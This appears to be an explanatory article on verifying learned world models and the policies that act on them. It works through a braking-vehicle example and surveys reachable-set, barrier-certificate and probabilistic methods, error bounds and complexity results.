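# Verifying a learned world model versus verifying the policy that acts on it

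## Three safety claims about an agent with a learned model

A world model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Engineers fit it to recordings of what happened after earlier actions instead of writing its rules by hand. Robots, driving systems and game-playing agents use such models to predict the results of an action before taking it, so a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look harmless.

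Verification means establishing, by proof or by measurement with a stated confidence, that a system meets a precise requirement. An agent with a learned model has two parts to verify: the model and the policy, which is the rule that picks the agent's actions. An engineer can prove that the policy is safe inside the model and can bound how far the model strays from the world, but these two results together don't establish that the agent is safe. For example, a car that brakes just short of an obstacle in the model may hit it in the real world, even if the model's error is within the bound. An engineer can establish safety in the real world by showing that the policy is safe in every world the model's error allows and giving evidence that the real world is one of them.

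### The parts of the system

For a vehicle approaching a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed, and the action at each moment is to brake or keep going. The transition model, or dynamics, gives the next state from the current state and action or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each possible next state. The true dynamics are written f, and the learned model that approximates them is written f̂. The policy, π, is the rule for choosing actions, such as "brake fully once the wall is 11 m away". Many agents don't have access to the state. A robot, for example, receives camera images, and its policy must choose actions from those observations.

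Policy and dynamics feed each other. The state determines the action, the action helps to determine the next state, and so on:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t)))

This is the closed loop, and a run is the sequence of states it produces. A safety specification is a precise statement of which states or sequences of states must not occur. In this example, the specification is that the vehicle never touches the wall.

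Computer scientists usually write this set-up as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts checks on policies by how much of the loop they include. In a step-wise check, the engineer looks for any input in a given range that makes the policy choose a forbidden action, which requires no dynamics. In a multi-step check, the engineer looks for a run of the closed loop that reaches an unsafe state. A step-wise check could confirm that a neural network orders full braking at every distance below 11 m, but not that 11 m is enough room. Checking that requires running the policy in some dynamics, and the result depends on which dynamics the engineer chooses.

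### How agents use a learned model

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, distinguishes between planning with a model, learning from imagined experience, and using a model to evaluate policies.

A planning agent uses its model while it acts. An optimiser proposes sequences of actions, the model predicts where each would lead, and the agent acts on the one that scores best. PlaNet, an early system of this kind, planned from raw pixels. The agent's policy is the optimiser and the model together, so retraining the model also changes the policy. The optimiser also tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, which is called model exploitation.

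Other agents train inside the model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers fitted a model to recorded play, froze it, then improved the policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) on sequences the model generated. Such a policy may not need the model after training, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, it can retain biases from the imagined experience.

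A model can also be used to test policies developed elsewhere. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, ran eight robot manipulation policies inside a model that generates video. Each policy chose an action from the generated frame, the model generated the next frame, and a vision-language model graded the resulting video from 0 to 5. Across 4,186 videos, the scores correlated at 0.989 with the policies' standing on a real-world leaderboard. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) applies a similar method to safety, altering the starting conditions to provoke unsafe behaviour. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the generated world.

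These uses require different things of the model. A model used to rank policies has to preserve their order, while one used to optimise a policy has to withstand what is in effect a search for its errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that researchers often justify a stronger use with evidence that only supports a weaker one.

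### The claims as formulas

Write Safe(π, g) for the statement that every run of policy π under dynamics g, from every allowed starting state, meets the specification. The policy claim is then

Safe(π, f̂)

One of the three safety claims concerns the policy and the learned model, but not the true dynamics. A certificate for this claim is any object that a second party can check, such as a proof.

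The model claim places the true dynamics inside an error set E, which holds all the dynamics compatible with the learned model and its error bound:

f ∈ E, where E = {g : ‖g(s, a) − f̂(s, a)‖ ≤ ε for every (s, a) in D}

The number ε is the largest error in the predicted next state, and D is the region of states and actions over which the bound holds. When the dynamics are random, the error is usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the predicted and true distributions.

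The combined claim puts the whole error set where the policy claim had a single model:

Safe(π, g) for every g ∈ E

If the combined claim holds and f ∈ E, then Safe(π, f), because what is true of every member of E is true of the real one, f. The difficulty is in establishing the two premises. E allows any behaviour outside D, so a proof of the combined claim must also show that no run leaves D.

The combined claim implies the policy claim, because the learned model always belongs to its own error set, but the policy claim does not imply the combined claim. Marzari and colleagues list among their field's open questions whether guarantees should apply to the policy, the closed loop, or whole sets of possible environments, and how to provide them with a reasonable amount of resources.

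Both premises have probabilistic versions. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, calls a policy uniformly safe if its probability of any violation stays at or below a chosen level under every model that was plausible at the start. The policy may learn and act differently in different worlds, but the guarantee must cover all of them because someone must certify the policy before anyone knows which world is the true one. The model claim may also be false with some probability if the bound comes from data. If the procedure that produces E misses the true dynamics with probability at most α, and the policy violates the specification with probability at most δ under each member of E, then the total probability of a violation is at most α + δ.

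### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle braking at a constant deceleration b from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2b. In the learned model, b is 5 m/s², so the stopping distance from 10 m/s is 10 m. The true value of b is 4 m/s², so the vehicle needs 12.5 m.

In the learned model, the policy that brakes at 11 m stops the vehicle with a metre to spare, and the one-line proof is that 10 is less than 11. In the world, the square of the speed after 11 m of braking is 100 − 2 × 4 × 11 = 12. The vehicle therefore hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s, even though the policy claim was true and the proof was sound.

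Suppose engineers test the brakes and establish that the model's value for b is off by at most 1.2 m/s², so that b ≥ 3.8. (The error set also includes brakes stronger than the model's, but those only shorten the stop.) This bound is correct, since the true value is 4, but the policy that brakes at 11 m still crashes. Its policy claim and model claim are both true, but the combined claim does not hold, because the error set allows b = 3.8, and with such brakes the vehicle needs 13.2 m to stop.

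With a policy that brakes at 13.5 m, both premises of the combined claim hold and the vehicle is safe. It stops about 0.3 m short of the wall with the weakest brakes in the set and a full metre short with the real ones.

When rain makes the road wet, b falls to 3 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to 16.7 m, so the agent, whose policy is to brake at 13.5 m, hits the wall at about 4.4 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it depends on the model claim, which is now false, so it doesn't apply to this road.

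| Deceleration b | Policy that brakes at 11 m | Policy that brakes at 13.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (learned model) | stops 1 m short | stops 3.5 m short |
| 4 m/s² (true, dry road) | hits the wall at 3.5 m/s | stops 1 m short |
| 3.8 m/s² (worst case in the error set) | hits the wall at 4.0 m/s | stops 0.3 m short |
| 3 m/s² (wet road, outside the set) | hits the wall at 5.8 m/s | hits the wall at 4.4 m/s |

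The engineers could have chosen the bound b ≥ 3 to cover the wet road too, but the vehicle would then have had to start braking at least 16.7 m from the wall on every approach, wet or dry. A wider error set is easier to justify, but it makes safety harder to prove. If the set includes a vehicle with no brakes, no policy that keeps heading for the wall can be proved safe. Much of the technical work on combined claims aims to ease this tradeoff.

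### Half an argument

An experiment with a small racing car shows the same pattern. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) modelled the car in a hallway, along with its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. They trained neural-network controllers in the model and used a verification tool to check that the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls during a seven-second run. One controller that passed the check hit a wall in all ten of its runs in the real hallway. The part of the model that predicts sensor readings was wrong. Some surfaces in the hallway reflected the laser, so the controller received data as if no obstacle stood in that direction. When the researchers covered most of the reflective surfaces, the same controller finished nine runs out of ten safely. Several other controllers also finished nine out of ten safely with the surfaces uncovered.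 A policy verified in a false model may therefore still work, through luck or unproven robustness, but the verification no longer gives a reason to trust it.

Even a very accurate model does not make the combined claim unnecessary. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the order in which a model ranks two actions. Conversely, a model can have the largest possible total variation error and still assign every policy its exact value, if the errors fall where they don't affect value. A small error can also make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose the vehicle's learned model has b = 4.04, within 1% of the true value, and the policy brakes at 12.4 m. The vehicle stops about 2 cm short of the wall in the model but hits it at 0.9 m/s in the world.

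More data does not fix this either if the policy treats the estimate as exact. Saligrama gives the example of a vehicle that measures its own braking n times, averages the noisy measurements, and approaches at exactly the speed that the average permits. The average is too high half the time, so the vehicle overshoots with probability 1/2, whether n is ten or ten million. More measurements make the overshoot smaller but no less likely. To bring the probability down to δ, the controller must subtract a margin from its estimate of at least (σ/√n) × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This margin shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. With noise of 0.5 m/s², 25 measurements and a 1% risk, it is about 0.23 m/s².

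Engineers also can't count on being able to tell from a failure which half of the argument was wrong. Zhu and colleagues split an agent's shortfall into the part that would remain if its decision procedure had a perfect model and the part that comes from the model's error. They then construct a family of worlds in which the split differs but the agent's recorded experience is identical, however many episodes it records. The missing information concerns actions the agent never tried. The vehicle's crash log would probably show which half was wrong, since it contains the measured deceleration, but a general agent's log may contain no comparable measurement, in which case engineers need to run experiments to find out.

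Researchers have proved combined claims. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, study one car following another in a single lane, and their condition uses the same braking distance, v²/2b. They assume that the following car can always brake at some guaranteed minimum and that the car ahead may brake at its maximum. They let braking power and reaction time vary within stated limits, and prove that the cars never collide, however long the trip. Because the proof uses symbols for these limits instead of numbers, it covers every admissible choice of them. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves a theorem of the same form for dynamics that the controller is still learning. It assumes limits on how sharply the true system can respond and on how much about it remains unknown, and proves that the policy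 the algorithm returns keeps that system within its constraints.

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that a policy that is safe in a simplified model has a calculable probability of being safe in the full system. That probability falls as the one-step mismatch between the model and the system grows. To compensate, one can require more safety in the simplified model than the full system needs, as braking at 13.5 m does.

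A model can also be wrong in a way that no margin would cover. When Prebet and colleagues moved from the written specification of their highway problem to its simulator, they found that the "brake" command did not always slow the car, because it only lowered the target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would receive a new target of 15 and speed up. An error set built around an uncertain braking force does not include a brake that accelerates, however wide the range of forces. Whoever writes down E decides what kinds of error are possible before measuring how large they are, and this choice may deserve more suspicion than the number ε.

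### What survives a change

A policy claim covers only one policy, so it needs a new proof each time engineers retrain the policy. A combined claim also needs a new proof, although it can keep the same error set. One way to avoid repeating these proofs is to use a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions from any policy.

Whether a claim about the model still holds after the policy changes depends on what the claim covers. A bound that holds for every state and action in a region applies under any policy. A bound on average error over recorded data may not hold under a new policy, because the data came from an earlier one. Yu and colleagues stress that a model can predict well what tends to happen under the policy that collected the data and be wrong about what would happen if the agent did something else. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn,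 Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor, then discovers a shortcut that promises a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there, and forklifts use it. The new policy has moved the robot to where the model has the least training data, and optimisation makes such moves likely.

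Delgrange concludes that training first and verifying afterwards is too brittle for agents that keep adapting, and favours checking each update. Delgrange builds on safe policy improvement, a method that keeps a set of plausible world models and accepts a new policy only if it is certifiably no worse than the old one under all of them. This gives a combined claim that compares the new policy with the old one and is renewed at every update. The established versions of the method need a great deal of data and do not scale beyond small problems.

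A change of environment works differently. The policy claim and the combined claim are theorems, so they remain true, but they may no longer apply. If worn brake pads reduce b from 4 to 3.9 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.8 m to stop, the dynamics are still in the error set, and the policy that brakes at 13.5 m needs no new proof. Rain takes the dynamics out of the set, so the existing proof no longer applies.

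| | Policy claim | Model claim | Combined claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | The model as it stands | That the evidence for the bound represents the stated region or distribution | The error set as it stands |
| Covers | Every run of one policy in one model | The model's predictions over that region or distribution | Every run of one policy under all dynamics in the set |
| Leaves out | The gap between model and world | What the policy does | Whether the world is in the set |
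| After a change of policy | Needs a new proof | Holds if the bound covers all actions in the region; may fail if it covers only the old policy's data | Needs a new proof, with the same error set if that still holds |
| After a change of environment | Still true of the model, perhaps irrelevant to the world | Holds only if the new dynamics stay within the bound | Still true, and still useful if the new dynamics are in the set |

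## Checking a policy against a fixed model

An engineer trying to prove the policy claim, Safe(π, f̂), treats the learned model as if it were the world. The model may be a set of equations, a table of probabilities or a neural network, and the proof does not depend on its accuracy. Many of the methods build on tools that check a neural network by itself.

### One decision at a time

In a single-decision check (the step-wise check mentioned earlier), the policy fails if any input in a set X produces an output in a forbidden set Y.

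Suppose a tiny network decides how hard the vehicle from the previous section brakes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), given its distance d from the wall in metres:

u(d) = 1 − ReLU(d − 11) + ReLU(d − 12)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This network doesn't brake at distances above 12 m, brakes harder at a steady rate as the distance falls from 12 m to 11 m, and brakes fully below that.

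First, let X be all distances d from 0 to 11 m and let Y be any command below 1. Then d − 11 is at most 0 and d − 12 is at most −1, so both ReLUs give 0, u is exactly 1, and the policy passes. This method, called bound propagation, calculates with a whole range of inputs at once, so a few lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many distances.

Now let X be all distances from 0 to 20 m and let Y be any command below 0 or above 1. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 9 and the second between 0 and 8, so u lies between 1 − 9 + 0 = −8 and 1 − 0 + 8 = 9. The network's true outputs all lie between 0 and 1, but these bounds are too loose to prove it because they combine the two ReLUs' ranges as if the ReLUs were independent, although both depend on the same d.

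Splitting the range of d tightens the bounds. From 0 to 11 m, u is 1. From 11 to 12 m, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so u lies between 0 and 1. From 12 to 20 m, plain ranges still give −8 to 8, but if the verifier keeps each ReLU as a formula in d, the terms cancel and u = 1 − (d − 11) + (d − 12) = 0. The policy passes again. Modern verifiers such as α,β-CROWN combine both ideas by carrying linear formulas through the network and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are inconclusive, which is called branch and bound.

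An exact solver instead treats each ReLU as a switch that is either on or off, and searches the combinations for an input that leads to a forbidden output. It either returns such an input, which is useful for debugging, or proves that there is none. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations. In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues compare, bound propagation outperforms exact solvers as the number of properties to check grows.

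Engineers may also want to know every input on which a policy misbehaves, so that they can retrain it on those inputs. For an aircraft collision-avoidance policy, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find this set. An approximate method, PREMAP, covered 91% of the set in 13 seconds. A method that gives up strict guarantees covered about as much in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

Neither of the two checks that the braking network has passed involved the brakes. If deceleration is proportional to u, a vehicle arriving at 10 m/s stops 1.5 m short of the wall with the model's brakes (5 m/s²) and hits it at 2.8 m/s with the real ones (4 m/s²). A single-decision check gives the same result for both sets of brakes.

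Policies with memory raise a further problem because their decisions depend on a hidden state built up from past observations. Marzari and colleagues point out that a verifier usually can't determine which hidden states a real history could produce. It may therefore report a failure that depends on a hidden state the agent could never reach.

### Reachable sets

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, were among the first to apply single-network verifiers to a closed loop. They looked for limits that the state could never cross, even if an adversary disturbed the system at every step. They also built an attack that exposed weaknesses that extensive random simulation had missed in a pole-balancing policy.

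The most direct way to verify a closed loop is to compute its reachable set. The engineer takes the set of allowed starting states, computes a set that contains every state the loop could be in one step later, and repeats:

X(t+1) ⊇ { f̂(s, π(s)) : s in X(t) }

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe in the model for that many steps. The symbol ⊇ means "contains", and the computed set is usually larger than the true one because finding the exact set is intractable for most nonlinear dynamics and neural policies. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to compute such sets with a single-network verifier by joining the policy and the dynamics into one computation, bounding its output, and feeding the bounds back in as the next input.

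A vehicle starts 11 m from the wall, moving at between 9 and 10 m/s, and brakes fully at the model's 5 m/s². After half a second, its speed is between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s and its distance from the wall is between 6.6 and 7.1 m. After one second, the ranges are 4 to 5 m/s and 3.5 to 4.5 m. After two seconds, the vehicle has stopped between 1.0 and 2.9 m from the wall. These ranges form boxes that include some impossible combinations, such as the lowest speed with the shortest distance, but none of these extra states leads to a collision here.

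Over-approximations cause larger errors when the state rotates. Suppose each step turns the state by 45° around a fixed centre, and the engineer encloses every new set in an upright square. Each new square must be √2 times as wide as the last to contain it after the turn. After eight steps the system is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times its original width, because each step encloses the already enlarged square from the step before. Control engineers call this wrapping error. If the enlarged set contains an unsafe state, the check is inconclusive, because the policy may still be safe.

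In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. Their own tool, CLIPPER, handled ten, more than any other. Four of the 12 specifications are false, so for those the tools could only compute the sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true ones. No tool could handle a drone with 12 state variables or a docking spacecraft with only four.

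On a problem with a unicycle-like robot, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while CORA, an older tool, took 13 seconds. Wrapping error probably explains the difference, because CLIPPER uses upright boxes and CORA uses shapes that can turn with the state. OVERTVerify, which passes the whole loop to a solver, took four and a half hours.

Engineers can also work backwards from a target, computing the states from which the loop could reach it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward reachable sets to reduce computation, although propagating a set backwards through a neural network is difficult.

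### When the model is a neural network

In the competition problems, the policy is a neural network but the dynamics are equations. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses a ReLU network for the dynamics as well. K steps of the closed loop then form one deep network in which the policy and the model alternate K times. A verifier can bound this network's output, but the bounds loosen as the network gets deeper, so an ordinary policy soon becomes impossible to verify.

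The researchers therefore trained policies to be verifiable. They trained each policy to be provably safe at step one, then at step two, and so on up to step K, penalizing it whenever a computed set overlapped the unsafe states. The algorithm also stores regions that came close to the unsafe states at earlier steps and keeps training on them, so that progress at step 30 doesn't undo the proof for step 10. To save memory, it divides the horizon into stretches and starts each one from the bounds at the end of the previous one. When the researchers couldn't get one policy to work for every starting state, they trained others for the remaining regions, and the agent picks a policy based on where it starts.

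They compared their method with five algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of steps over which they could verify safety from every starting state.

| Task | State variables | Wu and colleagues | Best of five baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
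| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 |

An episode lasts 500 steps, so even the longest of these proofs covers less than a fifth of an episode. The researchers also sampled ten million starting states per task, and their policies stayed safe for the whole episode every time. On lane following, the baselines were safe in at least 99.9% of such tests, yet the researchers couldn't verify any of them beyond eight steps. Failure to verify a policy is therefore weak evidence that it is dangerous. The verified policy also earned less reward on this task, averaging 214 against 383 for the best baseline. The rewards were closer on the other four tasks.

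The network in these proofs only approximates standard equations of motion, which themselves only approximate a real drone.

More recent tools are faster and handle more variables. Shen and Chou (2026) present DiffReach in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*. It runs on graphics processors and accepts networks for both the policy and the dynamics. For a simulated swarm of six drones with 72 state variables, it computed reachable sets over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs.

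Long horizons remain difficult to verify. When Shen and Chou extended a single-drone task to as much as five times its original length, the computed sets became infinitely large in 42% of the continuous-time runs. Splitting the starting set reduced that share to 24%.

DiffReach is fast enough for a planning agent to use while choosing its actions. The planner computes a reachable set for each candidate sequence of actions and lowers the sequence's score if the set is too large or includes an unsafe state. Shen and Chou used this planner on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Because the planner only lowers the score, a dangerous plan could still get the highest score if it did well enough on the task, so the engineer also has to check the chosen plan's reachable set.

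Shen and Chou also train the learned model itself to be easier to verify, by penalising it when small uncertainties grow into large reachable sets. This makes the sets much tighter and the predictions only slightly worse. But the penalty favours models in which disturbances die out, even if they don't in the real world, so engineers should measure the model's error after this training.

### Barrier functions

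A reachable-set proof normally stops at its horizon, whereas a barrier function can prove safety for all time. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions, given here in the form used by Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*:

1. B is positive at every unsafe state.
2. B is zero or negative at every starting state.
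3. Wherever B equals zero, the closed loop makes it decrease.

The system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because B would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out.

For the vehicle under full braking, B = v²/9.6 − d works. If the vehicle reaches the wall while moving, d = 0 and B is positive. At the start, with v = 10 and d = 11, B is about −0.58. With the model's brakes, B changes at a rate of v − (5/4.8)v, or about −0.04v, so it falls for as long as the vehicle moves. With the real brakes, the rate is v − (4/4.8)v, or about +0.17v, so the third condition fails and the proof, which covers the policy and the model as a pair, does not apply.

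In a model that advances in discrete steps, the state can jump across B = 0 without landing on it, so the conditions have to cover a whole step. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a function V that is at most β at every starting state and at least a larger number α at every unsafe state. From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, one step of the loop must lower V by at least a fixed amount. V therefore stays below α until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent never enters an unsafe state on the way. V also has a lower limit, so it can't fall forever, and the agent must eventually reach the goal.

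The verifier only has to check one step of the loop, however long the task takes. Mandal and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, where even the fastest policies they tried took about 50 steps on average. To trace a whole run, the verifier would need a copy of the policy network for every step.

Finding V is the hard part. Mandal and colleagues train the policy and V together as neural networks, check them with an exact solver, add training data around any counterexample, and repeat. With a 12-hour limit, the standard form of the certificate succeeded in only one of 25 attempts. Fixing V's value in advance on the goal and unsafe regions worked better, and chaining certificates worked better still. In a chain, each policy brings the spacecraft into the region where the next one takes over. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 m from the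 target along each axis and took 5.7 hours to produce. The policy networks had only two layers of 20 neurons.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification step. Ordinary training evaluates a candidate B at sampled states, so it can miss a violation between them. Their set-based training passes whole sets of states through the network and computes the loss from the worst value that the resulting bounds allow. For the first condition, the loss is zero only if the lower bound on B over the entire unsafe region is positive. For the third, the algorithm repeatedly splits the state space, discards the pieces that can't contain a point where B = 0, and then bounds B's rate of change over the remaining pieces. A total loss of zero proves that all three conditions hold everywhere.

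Set-based training succeeded on all 13 benchmarks, from ten random initialisations each. On a problem with eight variables, it took one second on average, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, took 48 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. FOSSIL was faster on some small problems. It solved one with two variables in 0.1 seconds, while set-based training took 19 seconds.

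The computation needed for one training iteration grows with the square of the widest layer and in proportion to the number of pieces that cover B = 0. The loss is not guaranteed to reach zero, and nothing is proved until it does. The benchmarks have only two to nine variables and their dynamics are equations, so they are much easier than a large learned model with a neural policy inside the loop.

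### Models with chance

Some models give probabilities instead of a single next state. If such a model has finitely many states, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance that a policy ever reaches an unsafe one. Once the policy is fixed, the probability p(s) of eventually failing from state s is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no unsafe state can follow. For every other state,

p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × p(s′)

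where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The checker solves these equations together.

Suppose a robot repeatedly crosses a warehouse aisle. On each crossing it collides with probability 0.001, finishes its shift with probability 0.2, and otherwise crosses again. The probability p that it collides before finishing its shift, however many crossings that takes, satisfies p = 0.001 + 0.799p, so p is about 0.005.

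The same approach can handle requirements about the order of events, such as "recharge before entering the aisle". The checker adds a small automaton that tracks how much of the requirement the agent has met, and analyses every combination of model state and automaton state. Marzari and colleagues warn that this combined system can be exponentially larger than the original. Continuous states make the problem worse, because dividing each of a drone's 12 state variables into only ten intervals produces 10¹² cells.

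Barrier functions also have a probabilistic form, which avoids this grid of states. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, applied it to learned models that add random noise to a neural network's predictions. Their B is never negative, is at most η at every starting state and at least 1 at every unsafe state, and its expected value rises by at most β per step while the system is in the safe region. The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least

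1 − (η + βN)

With η = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, for example, the system stays safe for 500 steps with probability at least 0.94. By 9,900 steps, the bound falls to zero and guarantees nothing, even if the system is very safe.

### The cost of exact answers

Verifiers rely on approximate bounds because exact checking is hard. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. Confirming that a given input is bad is quick, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a bad input whenever one exists in time polynomial in the network's size. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), the problem remains hard when the weights contain random noise, so the difficulty isn't confined to networks with finely tuned weights. Mapping all of a policy's unsafe inputs exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions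 to any NP problem.

NP-hardness does not determine how fast the running time must grow. To study this, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. Under this assumption, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) derives a lower bound on the time needed to decide whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output. The bound is roughly the size of the problem raised to a power that grows with (ℓ + d)², where ℓ is the number of layers and d the number of inputs.

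In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, with a computer-checked proof. The 2025 derivation is still valid, but its premise is false, so it no longer rules out a faster exact verifier. The NP-hardness results still stand because they never relied on the hypothesis.

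The refutation doesn't make verification faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

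## Checking a learned model against the world

Unlike a proof of the policy claim, evidence for the model claim, f ∈ E, can be reused with any policy and any safety specification, provided the agent stays in the region D that the bound covers. If brake tests show that b is at least 3.8 m/s² on dry roads, the same bound can be used whether the policy brakes early or late, and also for a new specification that the vehicle must stop at least 2 m from the wall. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) makes the same point about models with finitely many states, where estimating the transition probabilities doesn't depend on the objective.

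Showing that a model is accurate does not show that any action is safe. For example, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s may be 5 m from a wall and need 10 m to stop with the braking strength the model assumes. A perfect model correctly predicts a crash whatever the policy does.

### What samples cannot show

Suppose engineers measure the deceleration b at each whole-number speed from 1 to 10 m/s and get exactly the model's 5 m/s² each time. These measurements fit a world in which b is always 5, but they also fit one in which b falls in a straight line from 5 at 7 m/s to 1 at 7.5 m/s, then climbs back to 5 at 8 m/s. Any method that computes an error bound from the measurements alone gives the same bound in both worlds, so that bound must be at least 4 to be correct in both. A deeper dip would fit the data equally well, so no finite bound is correct in every world that fits. More measurements don't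 change this, because there are always gaps between the measured speeds.

Choosing the speeds at random doesn't help either. If the dip occupies 0.01% of the range, a thousand random measurements miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If a thousand random measurements show no large error, they support the weaker claim, with 95% confidence, that large errors occupy less than 0.3% of the range, but they put no limit on how large those errors could be.

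To bound a learned model's error everywhere, engineers have to make a regularity assumption, which is an assumption about how the dynamics behave between measurements. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) describes estimating the worst-case model error as "impossible in a general setting" and makes such an assumption for that reason.

### When the equations are known

Sometimes engineers already have the equations and train a network to replace them, because the network is faster to run or easier to analyse. In that case f is a formula, and a computer can check the network's error over a whole continuous region.

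Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, require a network N to satisfy

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the region

Every trajectory of the true equations is then also a trajectory of the network with a disturbance d added, where d is the difference between the true rate of change and N(x) and never exceeds ε. Anything an engineer proves about the network under every disturbance no larger than ε therefore holds for the true equations too.

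To find such a network, the researchers alternate between training and checking. After training on sampled states, they use dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, to search the whole region for a state where the error exceeds ε. If dReal finds one, they add samples near it and train again. If it proves there is none, the bound holds. Their method could analyse two systems whose equations become infinitely steep at some states. Flow*, an established reachability tool, could not handle either system. On an ordinary jet-engine model, their method was much slower, taking 215 seconds compared with 1.3 for Flow*. The networks had at most 28 neurons and the systems at most three variables, partly because dReal slows down sharply on larger problems.

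*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) avoids nonlinear solvers by dividing the region into boxes and replacing the equations in each box with a linear approximation plus a proven limit on its error. One test system is a water tank whose level x changes at the rate 1.5 − √x. Between x = 4 and x = 5, the tangent at the midpoint is never above the true curve and never more than 0.004 below it. To prove that the network's error is at most ε = 0.007, it is therefore enough to show that its output stays between 0.003 below the tangent and 0.007 above it. An ordinary network verifier can check this because both limits are straight lines.

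If the verifier finds a state where the network seems to fail, the algorithm evaluates the true equation there. Either the failure is real, or the linear approximation was too loose, in which case the algorithm halves the box and tries again. It also halves a box whenever the bound on the approximation's error is larger than ε. At the bottom of the tank, where x = 0.1, the curve bends so sharply that a box can be only about 0.08 wide. If an equation is linear, one box covers the whole region.

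The researchers compared this method with dReal on ten systems, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons. Their method certified all ten, each in under 100 seconds, while dReal exceeded a one-hour limit on eight. On the water tank, their method took 0.56 seconds and dReal took 459. The largest system was a spacecraft with five state variables and two controls. Because the controls are inputs to the network, the bound covers every action in the region.

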